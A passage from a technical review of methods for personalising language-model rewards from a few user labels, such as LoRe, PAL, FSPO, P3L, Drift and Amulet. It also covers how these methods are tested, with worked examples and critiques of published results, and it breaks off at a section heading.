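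An unusual combination of ordinary tastes causes a different problem. Suppose one earlier person likes dark, simple screens and another likes light, detailed ones. A new person who likes dark, detailed screens agrees with each of them half the time. Equal weights cancel out both preferences, so the system predicts indifference. If everybody in the bank prefers the simpler screen in every retrieved pair, no set of weights can make the system predict a preference for the more detailed one. More labels don't remove these limits, because the prediction is still a mixture of the same people's judgements.

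Adding a "none of these" option to the mixture can reveal a poor match. If this option gives every answer a probability of 0.5 and starts with the same weight as each of the two people, it has 84% of the weight after the eight choices. The system can then ignore the bank's personal weights and use a general model or ask for more labels.

Eight choices are weak evidence of a poor match, though. If the bank normally predicts 62% of a person's choices, it will get three or fewer of eight right for about 14% of ordinary people. The same will happen for 36% of people whose choices it can predict only half the time. A test that requires strong evidence of a poor match would therefore miss most outsiders, while one that accepts weaker evidence would reject many people whom the bank could help.

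Averaging with the person's own labels limits the error, but it also assumes that the new person comes from the same population as the earlier ones. In the football example, the combined estimate is on average less accurate than the person's own eight labels for anyone whose true share is more than 33 percentage points from the pooled average. If people's shares follow a bell curve, that is about one person in ten. Unlike a mixture, this estimate approaches the person's own view as they label more posts, because the weight on the pooled average falls from 44% with eight labels to 6% with a hundred. A system can get the same benefit by starting with the mixture's prediction and correcting it with the person's own labels on similar items.

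Existing tests provide little evidence about new users who differ from the earlier ones. The new users in the interface study came from a university mailing list and had some design experience, much like the people in the bank. In the CoPL study, every new user belonged to one of the simulated groups in the training data. PersonalLLM drew its new and earlier users from the same mixtures of ten reward models, so with 10,000 earlier users, a close match was nearly always available.

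P-GenRM's accuracy on PRISM ranged from 58% to 75% across prototypes, but chance could explain most of that spread, because half of the prototypes had 105 test examples or fewer. The results give no sign that accuracy was lower for people in small clusters. But those clusters came from the same dataset, so the results can't show how accurate P-GenRM would be for someone who fits none of them.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to testing this with questions from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites that the training data didn't cover. Given three past interactions per user, P-GenRM ranked six language models by how well they answered. The correlation between its ranking and a reference ranking averaged 0.638 across three subject areas, compared with 0.619 for a much larger model without personalised training. With only six models to rank, the correlation in each area changes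 in steps of 0.057, and P-GenRM was one step ahead in two areas and one step behind in the third. The reference ranking also came from other language models' scores rather than from the users.

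## Models trained in advance to adapt to a new person

Developers can use earlier people's choices once, to learn the main ways tastes differ, and then describe a new person with a few numbers. Most of the work in this parametric method happens before the new person labels anything. A label bank, by contrast, keeps the earlier choices and looks them up for each new person.

### Shared directions and personal weights

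Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, start from an existing reward model. They leave its weights fixed and use it to turn each answer, together with its prompt, into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. They then predict a choice between two answers with

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(DᵀVw)

Here D is the embedding of A minus the embedding of B. Each column of V is a reward direction that all users share, and multiplying D by a column gives A's lead over B in that direction. The person's weights w set how much each lead counts.

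Suppose two directions happen to measure brevity and warmth. Answer A is short and blunt, and answer B is longer and friendlier, so A scores 2 points higher on brevity and 3 points lower on warmth. Two people who weight brevity and warmth differently can rank the answers differently.

| Person | Weight on brevity | Weight on warmth | A's total lead | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 − 0.6 = 1.0 | 73% |
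| Ben | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 − 2.1 = −1.5 | 18% |

LoRe first learns V and the earlier people's weights together, by making their recorded choices as probable as possible. For a new person, it keeps V fixed and fits only w. With eight directions, V contains 32,768 numbers and each new person adds eight.

LoRe also requires the weights to be zero or more and to add up to 1. In the example, this leaves one unknown, the weight p on brevity. A's total lead is 2p − 3(1 − p), or 5p − 3, so a person with p = 0.6 is indifferent. If someone chooses A, their p is probably above 0.6.

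LoRe can't give anyone a negative weight on brevity, so people who like long answers need a separate direction. Eldagla and colleagues tested this on 60 artificial people, many of whom had opposite tastes. With one direction, LoRe gives everyone a weight of 1 and so makes the same predictions for everyone, and its accuracy was 50.9%. With two directions, its accuracy was 88.8%. Their own method, Reward Basis Decomposition, allows negative weights and reached 89.0% with one direction.

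### LoRe's published accuracy

Bose's group tested LoRe on new users in three datasets. Given nine choices from each of PersonalLLM's simulated users, LoRe predicted 93% to 96% of their other choices, compared with 86% to 93% for a single reward model fitted to everyone. But each simulated user is a weighted mixture of ten reward models, which is the form LoRe assumes. For 20 real people who compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 choices each, LoRe predicted 66% to 67% and the single model 60% to 64%. On PRISM, with about four choices per person, LoRe predicted 71.0% and the single model 61.0%.

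A bug puts these results in doubt. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted each preferred answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a code-style list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected answer by its punctuation. When they fixed the bug, LoRe's accuracy in their own run fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. They also report, citing private correspondence with LoRe's developers, that the bug affected the published figures.

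The size of the effect is unclear. The pooled model used the same embeddings and could have picked up the same brackets, yet it got only 61.0% on PRISM. Until someone repeats the original tests with corrected data, LoRe is more useful for its formula, which describes the approach clearly, than for its scores as evidence that the approach works.

### Choosing questions and starting weights

LoRe adapts matrix factorisation, a technique from recommender systems. The rewards form a table with a row for each person and a column for each answer. With 1,000 people and 10,000 answers, the table has ten million cells, nearly all of them unknown. If two directions explain everyone's tastes, the whole table can be computed from two numbers per person and two per answer, or 22,000 in total. A chatbot's next answer has no column in this table, so LoRe computes that answer's two numbers from its embedding.

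PReF, which Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues introduced in 2025, also factorises rewards, but it chooses which questions to ask each new person. This can reduce the number of labels needed, because many pairs give no information about a person's weights. If A scores 2 points higher than B on both brevity and warmth, its weighted total is also 2 points higher for anyone whose weights add up to 1, so Ana and Ben are equally likely to choose it. The pair in the table distinguishes them because they have to choose between brevity and warmth.

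With very few labels, the starting weights also matter. Meta Reward Modeling, a method from 2026, uses data from earlier people to find starting weights that can be adapted to a new person in a few steps of fitting. Suppose both weights start at 0.5, which gives A a 38% chance in the example, and the new person chooses A. If the weights don't have to add up to 1, one step of gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 changes them to about 0.62 and 0.31 and raises the predicted chance of A to 58%. After so little fitting, the prediction still depends heavily on the starting weights, so weights that are a good start for typical people may be a poor one for someone unusual.

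### PAL: mixtures of prototypes

Chen and colleagues describe a person by an ideal point, which represents the answer they would like best. In the first version of their method, PAL, the score of an answer x falls with its distance from this point:

score = −‖f(x) − f(a)‖², where a = w₁p₁ + … + w_K p_K

The p's are K prototypes, or typical ideal points, and f is a small neural network that maps answers and ideal points into a common space. PAL learns f and the prototypes from earlier people. For a new person, it fits only the weights, which must again be zero or more and add up to 1.

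An ideal point can express a taste for a moderate amount of something. If one prototype's ideal length is 100 words and another's is 600, a person with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has an ideal of 300 words, and prefers an answer of that length to a much shorter or much longer one. A single direction for brevity can't represent this, because it always favours the shortest answer or always the longest. A second version of PAL lets the ideal depend on the prompt, so that someone can want short recipes and long explanations. Bose and colleagues point out that this version is a special case of their own formula.

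Chen and colleagues also prove a result about how many labels each person has to give. For a new person, the extra error compared with the best possible shared model is at most of the order of

√((D² + DK²)/N) + √(K/m)

where D is the length of the embedding, N is the number of earlier people and m is the number of choices the new person makes. The first term is the error in what PAL learned from earlier people. The second is the error in the new person's weights, and it depends on the number of prototypes but not on the length of the embedding. With enough earlier people, the number of labels per person therefore grows with K, which may be two or five, and not with D, which may be in the thousands.

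The first term becomes small only when the number of people, N, is much larger than D². For an embedding of 1,000 numbers, D² is a million, and PRISM has only 1,500 people. The proof also assumes that f is linear and that the compared items are spread evenly over a sphere, so it explains why the method can save labels but is a poor way to estimate how many a real system needs.

On the Reddit summaries where the majority always picks the longer one and the minority the shorter, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of new people's remaining choices after seeing ten from each person. This was almost as accurate as its predictions for people in its training data. A competing method that learned a separate representation of each earlier user got 91% for those users but only 55% for new ones. The task is easy, though, since PAL only has to identify which of two groups a person belongs to.

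On Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of real choices between generated images, PAL matched or beat a much larger reward model. It did so even with a single prototype, which gives everyone the same prediction, so this improvement didn't come from personalisation. Chen and colleagues suggest that strict instructions to annotators had removed most of the differences in taste.

### Networks that take the labelled set as input

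A neural network can also go from the labelled set to a prediction without fitting any weights for the new person. The neural-process method that Kobalczyk's group used works broadly like this:

1. One network turns each labelled pair into a list of numbers.
2. The system combines these lists into a single code for the person, for example by averaging them, so that the order and number of labels don't matter.
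3. A second network takes the code and a new answer and produces a score.

To train the networks, developers repeatedly pick an earlier person, input some of that person's labels and adjust the weights to predict the rest. This is a form of meta-learning, or learning how to adapt. The networks can learn to use labels in ways that a fixed formula wouldn't allow, but training them requires labels from many earlier people.

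Sometimes the second network learns to ignore the code and makes the same predictions for everybody. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) reports this failure, called posterior collapse, in a related method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL). Their version of VPL also accepted only a fixed number of labels, so they had to train a new model for each size of labelled set.

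Group Preference Optimization (2024) applies the same idea to groups. A separate transformer, the type of network that language models use, takes a group's answers to some survey questions and predicts the group's preferences on others. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) describe this method as effective for structured surveys but untested on open-ended questions, which their paper studies.

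### FSPO: training on invented people

FSPO trains the language model itself to use a person's choices. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on prompts that contained several of one person's preference pairs and a new question. The training raised the probability of the answer that person would prefer relative to the one they would reject. After training, the weights stay fixed, and a new person's choices go into the prompt.

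This takes far more data than most collections of human preferences contain, so they generated over a million preferences for invented people. For their main test, Roleplay, they created 1,500 personas that varied in age, gender and location. Language models wrote the answers, and a model given the persona chose between them.

The answers to a question were too alike for preferences to differ, so Singh and colleagues had models list several viewpoints and write an answer from each. The personas were also too vague. If a description didn't mention food, the model might choose vegan recipes in one pair and a steakhouse in the next. When the model couldn't choose between two answers, they had it pick one at random and add a detail to the persona that justified the choice.

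These additions made the labels much more consistent. The average entropy of a label fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats (a fair coin toss has 0.69), roughly as if a labeller went from giving their usual answer 66% of the time to 97%. Consistent labels make it easier for a model to learn how to adapt, but real people are far less consistent than this.

The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of the original Llama model on Roleplay, according to a language model that was given the persona.

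| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Personal examples in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| Training to imitate preferred answers, based on Group Preference Optimization | 62.8% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Plain IPO, the training objective that FSPO builds on | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO, with the model first writing a description of the person | 90.3% |
| Original model with the true persona in its prompt | 90.9% |

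Plain IPO presumably uses no personal examples. If so, ordinary preference training accounts for more than half of the amount by which FSPO exceeds 50%. Writing a description first helped considerably, perhaps because Singh and colleagues trained the model to produce descriptions close to the true persona. No such description would be available for training on a real user. The judge also worked much like the model that labelled the training data, so the results partly measure how well FSPO learned that model's portrayal of each persona.

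Singh and colleagues also varied the number of labels in a simpler task, writing reviews that were positive or negative and concise or verbose. With four labels, FSPO won 78.4% of comparisons for the types of user in its training data and 71.3% for combinations of those types. With eight labels, it won 80.4% and 73.6%. The small improvement makes sense because a few choices are enough to show whether someone likes short reviews.

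The more important test used 50 real people, recruited evenly across genders and continents. Each person chose between pairs of answers, and these choices became their labelled set. They then compared FSPO's answers to 11 new questions with those of another model, without knowing which was which. FSPO won 68% of the comparisons with the original Llama model and 72% of those with a model fine-tuned to imitate a range of answers from the training data.

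Training on invented people produced answers that real people preferred. But neither competitor had been trained on the invented people's preferences, and plain IPO was not in the human test. FSPO's answers may have won largely because they were better for everyone, rather than because they suited each participant. Giving each participant some answers based on a stranger's labels would have separated these explanations. The questions were also about subjects such as hobbies and travel, because Singh and colleagues avoided political and moral values in their main experiments.

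### What the shared directions represent

The names "brevity" and "warmth" in the first example are labels of convenience that the choices alone don't determine. If weights can be negative, the system could replace the two directions with their sum and their difference. A's leads would then be −1 and 5 instead of 2 and −3, and Ana's weights would become 0.5 and 0.3, leaving her total at 1.0. Every prediction would stay the same, so no amount of data could show which pair of directions is real.

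For this reason Eldagla and colleagues interpret only combinations that such a change leaves alone. Reward Basis Decomposition splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation:

w = w̄ + δ

V w̄ is the direction everyone shares, and setting δ to zero leaves an ordinary reward model for the whole population. Fitting δ to 50 pairs from each of 60 new people still didn't help, giving 66.1% compared with 66.6% for the shared direction alone.

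The shared direction still predicted choices better than the original reward model, with 63.3% correct against 59.0% on PRISM and 70.5% against 63.6% on Community Alignment. However, the direction learned on PRISM predicted only 59.8% of choices on Community Alignment, which is worse than the original model, so a shared structure learned from one service may not suit another.

To find out what the direction measures, Eldagla and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of answers that differed in one quality, such as confidence or fluency. They averaged the differences between the paired answers' embeddings to get a direction for each quality. Seven of the eleven qualities matched the Community Alignment direction better than random directions would, and confidence, helpfulness and fluency matched it best. But no cosine similarity exceeded 0.08, so none of these qualities comes close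 to describing what the model learned. Answer length barely predicted people's choices.

Even these weak matches depend on which model wrote the examples. When a second model wrote answers from the same instructions, the directions for six qualities had an average similarity of only 0.67 to the first set. The similarity for repetition was −0.25, so those two directions were nearly unrelated or slightly opposed.

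Comparing directions by angle can also mislead. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted the method separately to two halves of the users, the two shared directions had a cosine similarity of 0.37, but their scores for answer pairs correlated at 0.92. Developers who want to tell users "you like warm answers" would do better to check which answers a direction ranks highly than to rely on its angle to a named concept.

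### Learning directions from anonymous choices

LoRe and PAL need data that shows which choices came from the same person. Many datasets don't record this, sometimes to protect privacy. Kalra and colleagues designed P3L to find the directions without this information, and tested it on simulated driving and robot tasks where users choose between recordings of behaviour.

P3L trains an encoder that turns each recording into an embedding. For every choice, it subtracts the rejected recording's embedding from the preferred one's. It then applies principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of points varies most, to these differences. If half the crowd always prefers fast driving and the other half slow driving, the differences in speed average zero but vary widely, so PCA can find that direction. P3L keeps each direction and its opposite, in this example one for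 people who like speed and one for people who dislike it.

For a new person, direction i gets a weight proportional to

exp(average of log sigmoid(wᵢᵀD))

where the average runs over the person's labelled pairs, and wᵢ is now a direction and not a personal weight. This resembles Bayes' rule, except that Bayes' rule would use the sum. Suppose the preferred recording leads by 2 in one direction in every pair, and so trails by 2 in the opposite direction. P3L gives the two directions weights of 88% and 12% whether there are five labels or 500, while Bayes' rule would give the first more than 99.9% after five.

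PCA makes little use of the crowd's choices. Reversing a choice changes D to −D, which lies on the same line through zero, at the same distance. The choices therefore affect the result only through the average difference, which is close to zero when tastes are evenly opposed. As a result, P3L's directions mostly describe how the recordings differ rather than what people care about. This works well if the recordings differ mainly in ways that matter to users, but if they differed mostly in something nobody cared about, PCA's first direction would describe that.

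The table shows average accuracy for new simulated users. In the version with identities, the encoder's training also uses information about who made each choice.

| Task | Labels per new user | One reward model | P3L without identities | P3L with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 30 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 60 | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Moving a humanoid robot | 250 | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
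| Four kitchen tasks | 180 | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

Without identities, P3L beat the single reward model on every task, though only slightly for the humanoid robot. It also worked for new users whose goal no earlier user shared, reaching 94% on the arm task and 78% on driving with 30 labels. This is less surprising if the directions come mainly from the recordings, because a goal can have a direction even if nobody in the crowd wanted it.

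Each simulated user cared about exactly one goal, so they were much simpler than real people. Predicting users' choices was also easier than training robots to act on them. In the kitchen with four tasks, robots trained on P3L's predicted rewards did what the user wanted 66% of the time with user identities but only 5% without them. Kalra and colleagues didn't test P3L on language models, although they built on earlier work that applied PCA to language-model embeddings.

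### Tastes that the shared structure can't express

All these methods need fewer labels because they assume that a new person differs from others in ways the model has already learned. If a person's taste depends on five independent traits, nearest-neighbour prediction could need thousands of labelled posts before most new posts had a close labelled neighbour, while a parametric method may need to estimate only five weights. In PAL's simulations, 40 choices from a new person were enough to predict that person's preferences almost as accurately as those of people in the training data.

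A few examples are no longer enough if the person's taste lies outside the shared structure. If PAL's prototypes represent preferences for 100 and 600 words, every mixture of them represents a preference within that range, so PAL treats someone who wants 1,000 words as wanting 600 at most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest adding prototypes as new kinds of user arrive. Similarly, LoRe can't learn that someone hates exclamation marks if none of its shared directions depends on them.

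More labels from a person can't raise accuracy above the limit set by the shared structure. Suppose the best score that structure can express has a correlation ρ with the person's true score, and both follow a bell curve. The highest possible accuracy at predicting which of two items the person scores higher is then ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

| Correlation with the person's true score | Highest possible accuracy |
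|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 56% |

A non-parametric method has no such limit if the embeddings capture what the person cares about, but it may need thousands of labels to outperform a parametric method that stops improving at 80%. For someone with ten labels, the parametric method is usually the better choice, provided that its training data included people with similar kinds of taste.

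A system can also use the parametric prediction as the starting score in the nearest-neighbour correction formula. This would help with exclamation marks only if answers that contain them have similar embeddings, and with ten labels the correction would rarely change a prediction.

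## From predicted preferences to changed outputs, and how this is tested

Without changing the language model, a system can use its predictions of a person's preferences to relabel an item, pick the best of several finished answers, or influence each token as the model generates it.

Relabelling needs a threshold, and 50% is often the wrong one. Suppose a filter estimates a 30% chance that a post will offend someone who minds seeing an offensive post three times as much as missing an acceptable one. The expected loss is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 from showing the post and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from hiding it, so the filter should hide it. The two losses are equal at 25%, which is therefore the right threshold for this person. This works only if the probabilities are accurate, which counting correct labels doesn't test.

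### Picking the best of several answers

The gain from best-of-N sampling depends on how accurate the scores are and on N, the number of answers the model writes. If predicted and true scores are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the chosen answer's true score is on average ρ × m standard deviations higher than a random answer's, where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The table gives this gain.

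| Accuracy on pairs | Best of 4 | Best of 16 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 62% | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 100% | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

Each further gain of similar size requires four times as many answers. The figures for 64 answers are probably too high, because searching through more answers makes over-optimisation worse. The gain is also small in practice if the answers are nearly alike, since the person may then hardly notice a difference of one standard deviation.

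### Steering each token with a reward

Reward-guided decoding can produce an answer that the model would hardly ever write unaided. If π(y | x) is the probability that the language model gives answer y to prompt x, and r is the person's reward, the ideal is to draw answers from

π*(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

A large β keeps the answers close to the model's usual ones. To turn these values into probabilities, the system would have to add them up over every possible answer, which is impossible, so practical methods work one token at a time. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, use a rule called ARGS. At each step, it takes the language model's most probable next tokens and picks the token v with the highest

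score(v) = log π(v | x, text so far) + λ r(x, text so far + v)

Suppose a reply could begin with "Dear", which has a probability of 0.6, or "Hey", which has a probability of 0.3. The person likes casual answers, so the reward is −0.5 for "Dear" and +0.5 for "Hey". With λ = 1, "Dear" scores −1.01 and "Hey" scores −0.70, so the reply begins with "Hey". Lowering λ to 0.5 changes the scores to −0.76 and −0.95, so the reply begins with "Dear" instead.

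The right λ depends on the reward model, because even models trained in the same way can produce rewards of different sizes. A more basic difficulty is that reward models usually learn from complete answers, while decoding requires scores for unfinished ones. The first word of an answer may give little indication of whether the whole answer will suit the person.

### Drift: weights for a list of attributes

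Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, avoid training a reward model. Their method describes a person by weights on attributes such as "concise" or "emotional":

1. Write a neutral instruction, such as "You are an AI assistant", and a version for each attribute, such as "You are an emotional AI assistant".
2. For each answer in the person's preference pairs, have a small language model compute the answer's log-probability under each attribute's instruction, and subtract its log-probability under the neutral one. An answer that becomes more probable under the "emotional" instruction counts as emotional.
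3. For each attribute, subtract the rejected answers' scores from the preferred answers' scores and combine the results over all pairs.
4. Rescale the resulting list so that its squares add up to 1. These are the person's weights, p.

If the preferred answers lead by 1.2 on "concise" and trail by 0.9 on "emotional", the rescaled weights are 0.8 and −0.6. This requires no training, either beforehand or for each person. But rescaling discards the strength of the evidence, so leads of 0.012 and −0.009, which could easily be noise, give the same weights and change the text just as much. The calculation also ignores overlap between attributes, so an attribute listed under two near-synonyms would count almost twice.

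To write an answer, Drift adjusts the large model's logits, the raw scores that it converts into probabilities for the next token:

h = h_large + (1/β) Σ pᵢ(hᵢ − h₀)

Here hᵢ is the small model's logits with attribute i's instruction, and h₀ is its logits with the neutral instruction. Kim and colleagues started with about 40 attributes and kept the seven with the largest weights, so the small model runs eight times for each token, once per attribute and once with the neutral instruction. Both models must split text into tokens the same way.

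In the main test, GPT-4 played invented people and labelled thousands of pairs for each. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the unguided model's after 100 labels. A reward model trained on all of the invented person's labels and a GPT judge each evaluated the answers separately.

| Method, with Llama 8B | Reward model | GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with DPO, which learns directly from preference pairs | 53% | 52% |
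| ARGS | 51% | 50% |
| Best of 10 | 53% | 54% |
| Drift | 61% | 63% |

ARGS and best-of-10 used a small reward model trained on the same 100 labels, so Drift may have outperformed them because it learned the preferences better, not because its decoding is better. Using Drift's weights to pick the best of ten answers would have separated the two explanations.

The only choices from real people came from six PRISM participants with more than 50 pairs each. Drift predicted these choices better than small reward models did, but the participants never judged its answers. Drift's weights are easy to inspect. For one participant, who used chatbots only to learn languages, the strongest preference was for "concise", while "old-fashioned" and "proverb" scored among the lowest. The February preprint concludes that Drift significantly outperforms standard RLHF methods, but the version published at EMNLP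 in November claims only comparable performance.

### Amulet: amplifying a written preference

*Amulet* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written preference instead of labels. For every token, the language model computes one set of probabilities with an instruction such as "be concise" in its prompt (π₁) and another without it (π₀). Amulet then repeatedly updates π₁ to increase its difference from π₀, with penalties for moving too far. The paper gives a formula for each update, so the repetitions take little compute.

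Each update is a weighted sum of log-probabilities, so the final probabilities always have the form

π(v) ∝ π₀(v) × (π₁(v)/π₀(v))^m

Ordinary prompting corresponds to m = 1. With the paper's settings and 60 updates, m is about 5.6. If only two tokens are possible and the instruction alone raises the probability of one from 20% to 25%, Amulet with these settings raises it to about 56%.

Zhang and colleagues tested 64 combinations of four models, four sets of questions and four preferences. A reward model scored Amulet highest in 75% of them. With Llama 3.1 8B and the preference "creative", the average score was 0.33 without the preference in the prompt, 0.34 with it and 0.56 with Amulet. GPT-4o also preferred Amulet's answers, but no people judged them. Exaggerating the preference further, with more than about 80 updates, tended to lower the scores.

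To use Amulet for someone who has only labelled examples, a system would first have to describe that person's taste in words. Amulet would then amplify any mistake in the description.

Two related methods change decoding in other ways. In *Persona-judge* (2025), a model proposes tokens to suit one preference, and a second model with a different preference accepts or rejects them. *Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (2025) first fine-tunes the model on the user's data, which changes its weights, and then uses reward-guided decoding.

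### Does an accurate reward model guide text well?

Rezk and colleagues tested whether reward models that predict a person's choices also work for decoding. They measured reward accuracy, which is ordinary pairwise accuracy, and policy accuracy, which uses the whole decoding score. For a finished answer y, that score is

Σ [log π(yₜ | x, earlier tokens) + λ r(x, text up to yₜ)]

and policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher total. The study covers six personal methods and three datasets.

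| Dataset | Earlier users (pairs each) | New users (pairs each) |
|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, summaries of Reddit posts with simple differences in style | 10 (2,097) | 31 (100) |
| PRISM | 1,232 (22) | 139 (15) |
| Pref-LaMP, titles of research papers | 485 (49) | 126 (49) |

Four of the methods (LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL) learn from earlier users how tastes differ. MPU gives each user a small separate network, and P-DPO trains the language model directly on preferences. All the methods trained shared parts beforehand. The next table gives the results on TL;DR with a 1.7-billion-parameter language model.

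| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| One pooled reward model | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| Language model without a reward | – | 64.6% |

PAL had the highest reward accuracy, 87.0%, but the version tested could not guide decoding. LoRe lost almost no accuracy when the researchers used it in the decoding score, whereas MPU lost more than 20 points.

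Kendall's tau measures how closely the ranking of methods by reward accuracy matches their ranking by policy accuracy. It is 1 for the same order and −1 for opposite orders, and averages 0 for unrelated orders. Across three sizes of language model, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.31. At 0.08, the method with the higher reward accuracy also has the higher policy accuracy in only 54% of pairs of methods. But with about eight methods, two unrelated rankings often have a tau as high as 0.3 or as low as −0.3 by chance. The results therefore rule out a very close link but not a moderate one.

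Every guided method except LoRe did worse than the unguided language model, but that comparison may be unfair. In the paper's formulas, the unguided score is the average log-probability per token, while the guided score uses the sum, which penalises long answers. At an average of −2 per token, a 30-token summary gets −60 and a 40-token one gets −80, so the longer summary needs over 20 points more from the reward to score higher.

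On PRISM, the pooled reward model predicted new people's choices better than any personal method did.

| Method | Reward accuracy, one pair per person | Reward accuracy, all test pairs | Policy accuracy (7-billion-parameter model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled reward model | 77.9% | 64.5% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% | 59.2% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% | – |
| VPL | 68.4% | 60.3% | 63.8% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% | 57.6% |

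The main results use only one test pair for each of the 139 people, to save computing time, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. When all the test pairs are used, every score is lower and the pooled model's lead over PReF shrinks from 3.6 points to 1.8, though the pooled model still ranks first. VPL has much lower reward accuracy than the pooled model, but its policy accuracy is slightly higher with the two smaller language models and slightly lower with the two larger ones.

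These results are worse than those the methods' developers published. Rezk and colleagues also failed to reproduce LoRe's PRISM results using LoRe's released code. They found that PReF's PRISM results came from choices simulated by GPT-4o-mini. In that data, exactly 50 simulated users judged each pair, which makes users much easier to compare than in the real dataset.

### Pref-LaMP: comparing the output with what the person wrote

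The third dataset allows generated text to be checked without a reward model or an AI judge. Rezk and colleagues built it from researchers' abstracts and paper titles. In each preference pair, the preferred title is the researcher's own and the rejected one belongs to a paper with a similar abstract. The language model also wrote titles for new abstracts, and the main score was ROUGE-1, which measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one.

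| ROUGE-1, by number of parameters | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples or reward | 40.3 | 43.8 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward model | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 41.4 | 45.5 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Eight random examples from the same person | 38.2 | 43.1 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Eight retrieved examples from the same person | 40.0 | 44.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

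With the largest model, using retrieved examples scored about 3 points higher than the best reward-guided method. It scored lower with the two smallest models, so the advantage depends on whether the model can use the examples.

The pooled reward model got 85.0% of the preference pairs right and LoRe got only 65.6%, yet the titles they guided scored almost exactly the same. The reward probably had little influence on which title the model wrote. Rezk and colleagues chose λ partly by fluency and ROUGE-1, which may have favoured a small value. The slight gain over the unguided model may therefore come from something else the guided methods share, such as always picking the top-scoring token.

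They also repeated an evaluation common in earlier work, in which the reward model that guides the text also scores it. The pooled reward model rated its own guided titles above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, although the actual gain was only 0.3 to 1.6 ROUGE-1 points. With the largest language model, GenARM, a reward model designed to score text token by token, rated its own titles higher 99.8% of the time, but their ROUGE-1 score was 0.3 points lower than that of the unguided titles.

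The study's reward models were small, with about 135 million parameters for TL;DR and 500 million for the other datasets. Larger ones might guide text generation better. The researchers left out best-of-N sampling because it is slow, so the results are not evidence against it. In that method, the reward model scores finished answers, as it was trained to do.

Writing titles is also a narrow test of personal taste. Most of a title's words come from the subject of the paper, and a title in the right style can score badly if it uses different words. A judge can also get many of the preference pairs right by checking how well each title fits the abstract, without knowing anything about the author. The examples may have helped by showing what titles in the researcher's field look like. Rezk and colleagues recommend retrieved examples for models with at least 3 billion parameters, but they report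 no test with another researcher's examples, so it is unknown how much of the 3-point gain is personal.

### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* tests whether a model can identify which of two good answers meets a particular user's needs. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of about five points the user wanted covered. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. Human raters scored the first kind 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5 for covering the points and the second kind 1.4 to 1.5.

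The models below, which were current in early 2026, saw only the question and the two answers.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| InternLM2 7B reward model | 66.0% | 71.7% | 75.0% |

Gemini may lead partly because it wrote the answers. It scored 98% to 99% when its prompt included the user's list, so the pairs are not ambiguous. The gap between these scores and those in the table shows how much it helps to know what the user wants.

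Models can score over 70% even with no information about the user. The paper suggests that this is because personal wishes partly overlap with what everyone wants. Another reason is that the rejected answers were generally somewhat worse. On questions about society, for example, raters gave them 4.3 for helpfulness, compared with 5.0 for the preferred answers. Simple classifiers given only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of words like "the", scored 61% to 65%. Rewording all the answers changed six reward models' accuracy by at most 2.1 points, so these models probably don't depend on particular phrases, but rewording wouldn't remove a difference in helpfulness.

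The benchmark doesn't test learning from labels, because each user has only one pair. Users do have a history of past questions, but putting it directly into the prompt made most reward models worse. The history helped more when a separately trained model first used it to predict what the user wanted.

In the same paper, six reward models also picked the best of 16 answers written by a small language model. Their ranking on this task had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking on the benchmark. The paper treats this as support for the benchmark because two older benchmarks reached only 0.09. But with only six models, a correlation of 0.26 could easily arise by chance. The 1.8-billion-parameter InternLM2 model, for example, had the lowest benchmark accuracy but ranked second of the six at picking answers.

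### How to design a test

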